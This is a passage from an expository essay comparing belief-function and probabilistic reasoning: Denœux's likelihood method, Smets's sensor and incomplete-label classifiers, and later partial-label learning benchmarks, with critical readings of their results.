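Denœux's method has a different weakness, which is that its result depends on whether we combine observations before or after building a belief function. Suppose the patient has the rash but also tests negative on an independent test, which is negative for 20% of people with A and 60% of people with B. The joint likelihoods of A and B are 0.16 and 0.24, which give A a likelihood-based betting probability of 1/3. If we instead build a belief function from each observation and combine the two by Dempster's rule, the betting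 probability of A is 0.375. Shafer proposed the likelihood-based method in 1976 but later rejected it because of this mismatch. Denœux admits that nobody has convincingly explained the mismatch, and suggests that different kinds of evidence may need different rules of combination.

Smets's theorem gives the same result in either order, a property he considers essential. He therefore keeps Dempster's rule and gives up the likelihood principle, while Denœux does the reverse. Cuzzolin notes that Moral has criticised the axioms behind the likelihood-based method. Denœux bases his case for the likelihood principle on Allan Birnbaum's proof that it follows from two milder principles: that a summary which keeps all the relevant information is as good as the full data, and that experiments nobody carried out don't matter.

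Default priors for continuous unknowns also face an objection based on error rates. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) reviews the *false confidence theorem*, which applies to any method that turns data into a continuous probability distribution over an unknown quantity. For any such method and any frequency below 100%, some false hypothesis gets high probability at least that often. Suppose a drug's true effective dose is 5 mg. The hypothesis that the dose differs from 5 mg by more than 0.001 mg is then false, but a posterior spread over several milligrams will almost always give it a probability near 1.

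Some critics consider such hypotheses trivial, but Martin replies that the problem also affects ordinary-looking ones. The theorem is a reason not to treat a uniform prior as harmless in general, but it doesn't cover a choice between two diseases, so it is no argument against 0.667 for the patient. Martin's alternative uses possibility distributions, as Denœux's nested belief function in effect does, and adds guarantees about how often the method misleads.

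### Sensors trained on different classes

Sometimes information about whole classes is missing. In an example from Smets, one sensor is trained to distinguish airplanes from helicopters, and another to distinguish helicopters from rockets. For a new object, the first sensor assigns 0.6 to "airplane", 0.1 to "helicopter" and 0.3 to "airplane or helicopter". The second assigns 0.7 to "helicopter", 0.2 to "rocket" and 0.1 to "helicopter or rocket".

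Smets combines the two sensors' reports in a way that agrees with Dempster's rule on the class they share. The pignistic probabilities are 0.455 for an airplane, 0.355 for a rocket and 0.19 for a helicopter. "Helicopter" comes last, although the rocket sensor favoured it, because the airplane sensor was trained on helicopters and mostly reported something else. The rocket sensor was not trained on airplanes and may have misclassified one as a helicopter.

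To use probabilities, we would have to work out how much each sensor should give to the class it has never seen. Smets illustrates this with four possibilities, a to d, when we know only the probability of a given "a or b". He says maximum entropy gives c and d 0.25 each, but that is right only if a and b are equally probable. Otherwise this is the Judy Benjamin problem again, and if the odds of a to b are 3:1, maximum entropy gives c and d about 0.266 each. Smets's complaint that the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of how to list the possibilities still applies.

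### Labels that say only "A or B"

Training data can also have incomplete labels. In another of Smets's examples, a clinic in the 1980s classified 300 patients as having form A or form B of a disease. Doctors then recognised a third form, C, and classified 200 newer patients as A, B or C. An old label of "A" now means "A or C", and an old "B" means "B or C". Nobody can re-examine the early patients, but discarding their records would waste more than half the data.

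Thierry Denœux devised a classifier in 1995 that can use all 500 records, and Smets describes it in these steps:

1. Measure the distance d between the new patient and each patient in the records.
2. For each recorded patient, put a mass f(d) on that patient's set of possible labels and the rest on the whole frame. The function f falls as the distance grows, so this is discounting by distance.
3. Combine all these belief functions by Dempster's rule.
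4. Calculate the pignistic probabilities and choose the most probable class.

Suppose only two recorded patients are close to the new one. One is labelled "A or B" with mass 0.8, and the other "A or C" with mass 0.5. Dempster's rule puts 0.4 on A, 0.4 on "A or B", 0.1 on "A or C" and 0.1 on the whole frame. The pignistic probability of A is about 0.683, although neither neighbour was labelled simply "A".

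Maximum entropy suggests a simpler method: divide each neighbour's mass equally among its possible labels and add up the shares. This gives A a probability of 0.5 and also makes it the best choice. But the two methods can disagree. If one neighbour has a mass of 0.55 on "A" and two others have 0.5 each on "B or C", equal division favours A, while the belief-function classifier prefers B or C. This is because Dempster's rule treats the neighbours as evidence about a single fact, so the two pieces of evidence against A reinforce each other.

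### The case studies

Y. De Smet tested the classifier in 1998, and Smets reports six of the studies. Three used artificial data with incomplete labels, drawn from normal distributions with equal spread in every direction. The benchmark was linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that draws straight boundaries between classes. It is the best possible method for data of this kind, and it had the exact labels. Each study had five runs, whose averages are in brackets:

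| Classes | Labels for the belief-function classifier | Its accuracy | Discriminant analysis with exact labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, in a triangle | Always two possible classes | 89–94% (92.2%) | 92–94% (93.2%) |
| Three, in a row | Two possible classes for members of the middle class only | 89–94% (92.6%) | 95–96% (95.4%) |
| Five, in five dimensions | A coin toss decided whether to add each wrong class | 80–86% (83.2%) | 85–89% (86.8%) |

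In the study with five classes, each label left three classes possible on average, so losing fewer than four points is a good result. But discriminant analysis with exact labels serves only as a ceiling on performance. The studies didn't test any other method on the same incomplete labels, so they don't show that leaving mass undivided helped.

Equal division might have done just as well. In the triangle, half of the A cases had the label "A or B" and half had "A or C". Near the centre of that group, equal division would give A about 1/2 and the other classes about 1/4 each, which is enough to pick the right class. In the row of three, only members of the middle class, C, had the labels "A or C" and "B or C", so a statistician who knew how De Smet assigned the labels could have recovered every exact label.

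The other three studies used exact labels. As the spread of the data grew, the belief-function classifier stayed within two points of linear discriminant analysis. When the classes had unequal spreads, it scored 73% and discriminant analysis scored 51%, which Smets takes as a sign of robustness. Discriminant analysis of this kind assumes equal spreads, so the result shows that a flexible method can beat one whose assumptions are false and is unrelated to incomplete labels.

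The classifier was compared with two nearest-neighbour methods and a neural network on standard data sets such as measurements of irises. It came last in three of the six comparisons, so Smets overstates its results in calling them as good as the others'. On diabetes data it scored 93.5%, while the others scored between 97.3% and 99.1%.

Smets thought that the probability solution is often the best one when its assumptions are close to the truth, and that belief functions are then unnecessary. In his view, the advantage of belief functions is that their results get worse more slowly as the assumptions move away from reality, and he cited a 1997 study of missile recognition as support. He also acknowledged that thorough comparisons were missing and called for benchmark tests.

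### Later tests

Learning from labels such as "A or B" is now its own field, called *partial-label learning*. In *Partial-Label Learning with a Reject Option*, Fuchs, Kalinke and Böhm (2024) tested a classifier closely similar to the one Smets described. It assigns half of each neighbour's mass to that neighbour's set of possible labels and half to the whole frame. It then combines the masses using Yager's rule, which moves any conflicting mass to the whole frame instead of rescaling.

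The method can also return no prediction. It predicts a label only if the belief in that label exceeds the plausibility of every other label, which means that every distribution in the credal set ranks the predicted label first. A single distribution can't provide this test because its belief and plausibility are equal.

There were nine baselines, ranging from PL-KNN, in which the neighbours vote for their possible labels, to five neural networks. One of the networks, PRODEN, gradually shifts weight towards the labels that it finds most probable. The table gives average accuracies:

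| | Fuchs and colleagues | PL-KNN | PRODEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small data sets with wrong labels added by class | 80.8% | 81.2% | 81.6% |
| Real data with incomplete labels | 52.0% | 53.4% | 64.2% |
| All settings, rejecting about half the cases | 95.5% | 91.2% | 94.0% |

When every method had to classify every case, leaving mass undivided did not improve accuracy over PL-KNN. It helped when the method could decline difficult cases and pass them to a person. Fuchs and colleagues' method had the lowest total penalty when the penalty for declining was at most a fifth of that for a mistake, but other methods did better when it was higher. This fits Smets's view that belief functions are useful for recording how much is unknown. However, PL-KNN also combines its neighbours differently, so the undivided mass may not explain the whole difference.

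The largest recent benchmark includes no belief-function method. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 algorithms on 11 real-world data sets. The reasons for building the benchmark also cast doubt on earlier results. Most earlier papers had tuned their methods on exactly labelled examples, although the problem assumes there are none, and two papers had ranked the same algorithms differently on the same data.

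Some of the 27 algorithms average over the possible labels, which resembles the equal division that maximum entropy prescribes for "A or B" alone. Others, such as PRODEN, are designed to identify the true label. Wang and colleagues had ten people label each image in a standard collection, then pooled their labels. With one type of neural network, PRODEN reached 86.0% accuracy on the pooled labels, while the better of two averaging methods reached 74.2%. When they kept only the largest set of labels that any one person gave each image, the true label was missing more often, and the two methods were almost level at 75.0% and 75.2%. The other averaging method scored only about 55% in both cases, so the choice of training penalty also mattered a great deal. No algorithm was best in every test, and many simple ones matched or beat complicated ones.

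*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two principles. One of its experiments uses *label smoothing*, a common training technique that takes a small share of probability, such as 0.05, from an image's label and spreads it evenly over the other classes. If we know only that the label's probability is at least 0.95, this is the maximum-entropy distribution. Wang and Chau instead leave the 0.05 free to go to any class. This corresponds to the least committed belief function, which has 0.95 on the label and 0.05 on the whole frame.

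Although the labels match the two principles, the training method mixes them. It trains the network to make two predictions for each image, one against the worst allowed placement of the 0.05 and one against the best, and then averages them. By the worst-case theorem that Williamson uses, the ideal pessimistic prediction for a single image is the maximum-entropy distribution, which gives the label 0.95. The ideal optimistic prediction gives it 1, so the average is 0.975.

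The baselines were six other methods of estimating uncertainty, including evidential deep learning, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of five networks. All six were trained on the evenly smoothed labels. On a collection with ten classes, Wang and Chau's method reached 95.5% accuracy, and the baselines ranged from 93.4% to 95.4%. The average gap between its predicted probabilities and its accuracy was 1.5 points, against at least 3.5 for the others. Part of this advantage may come simply from averaging, which undoes half of the smoothing. With a hundred classes, the ensemble was more accurate than Wang and Chau's method, at 80.3% against 79.3%.

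Wang and Chau also used images that about 50 people had each labelled. If 40 people choose "cat" and 10 choose "dog", their method keeps only "at least 0.8 for cat" and discards the fact that the other votes were for "dog". This doesn't follow from minimal commitment, which applies only to belief functions that fit all the evidence. The method's accuracy was 87.0%, level with the ensemble's.

None of these experiments directly compares minimal commitment with maximum entropy. A direct comparison would train the same classifier twice on the same incomplete labels, once leaving each label's mass on the whole set of possible classes and once dividing it evenly among them. Everything else would have to stay the same, including the rules for combining evidence and for declining to classify.
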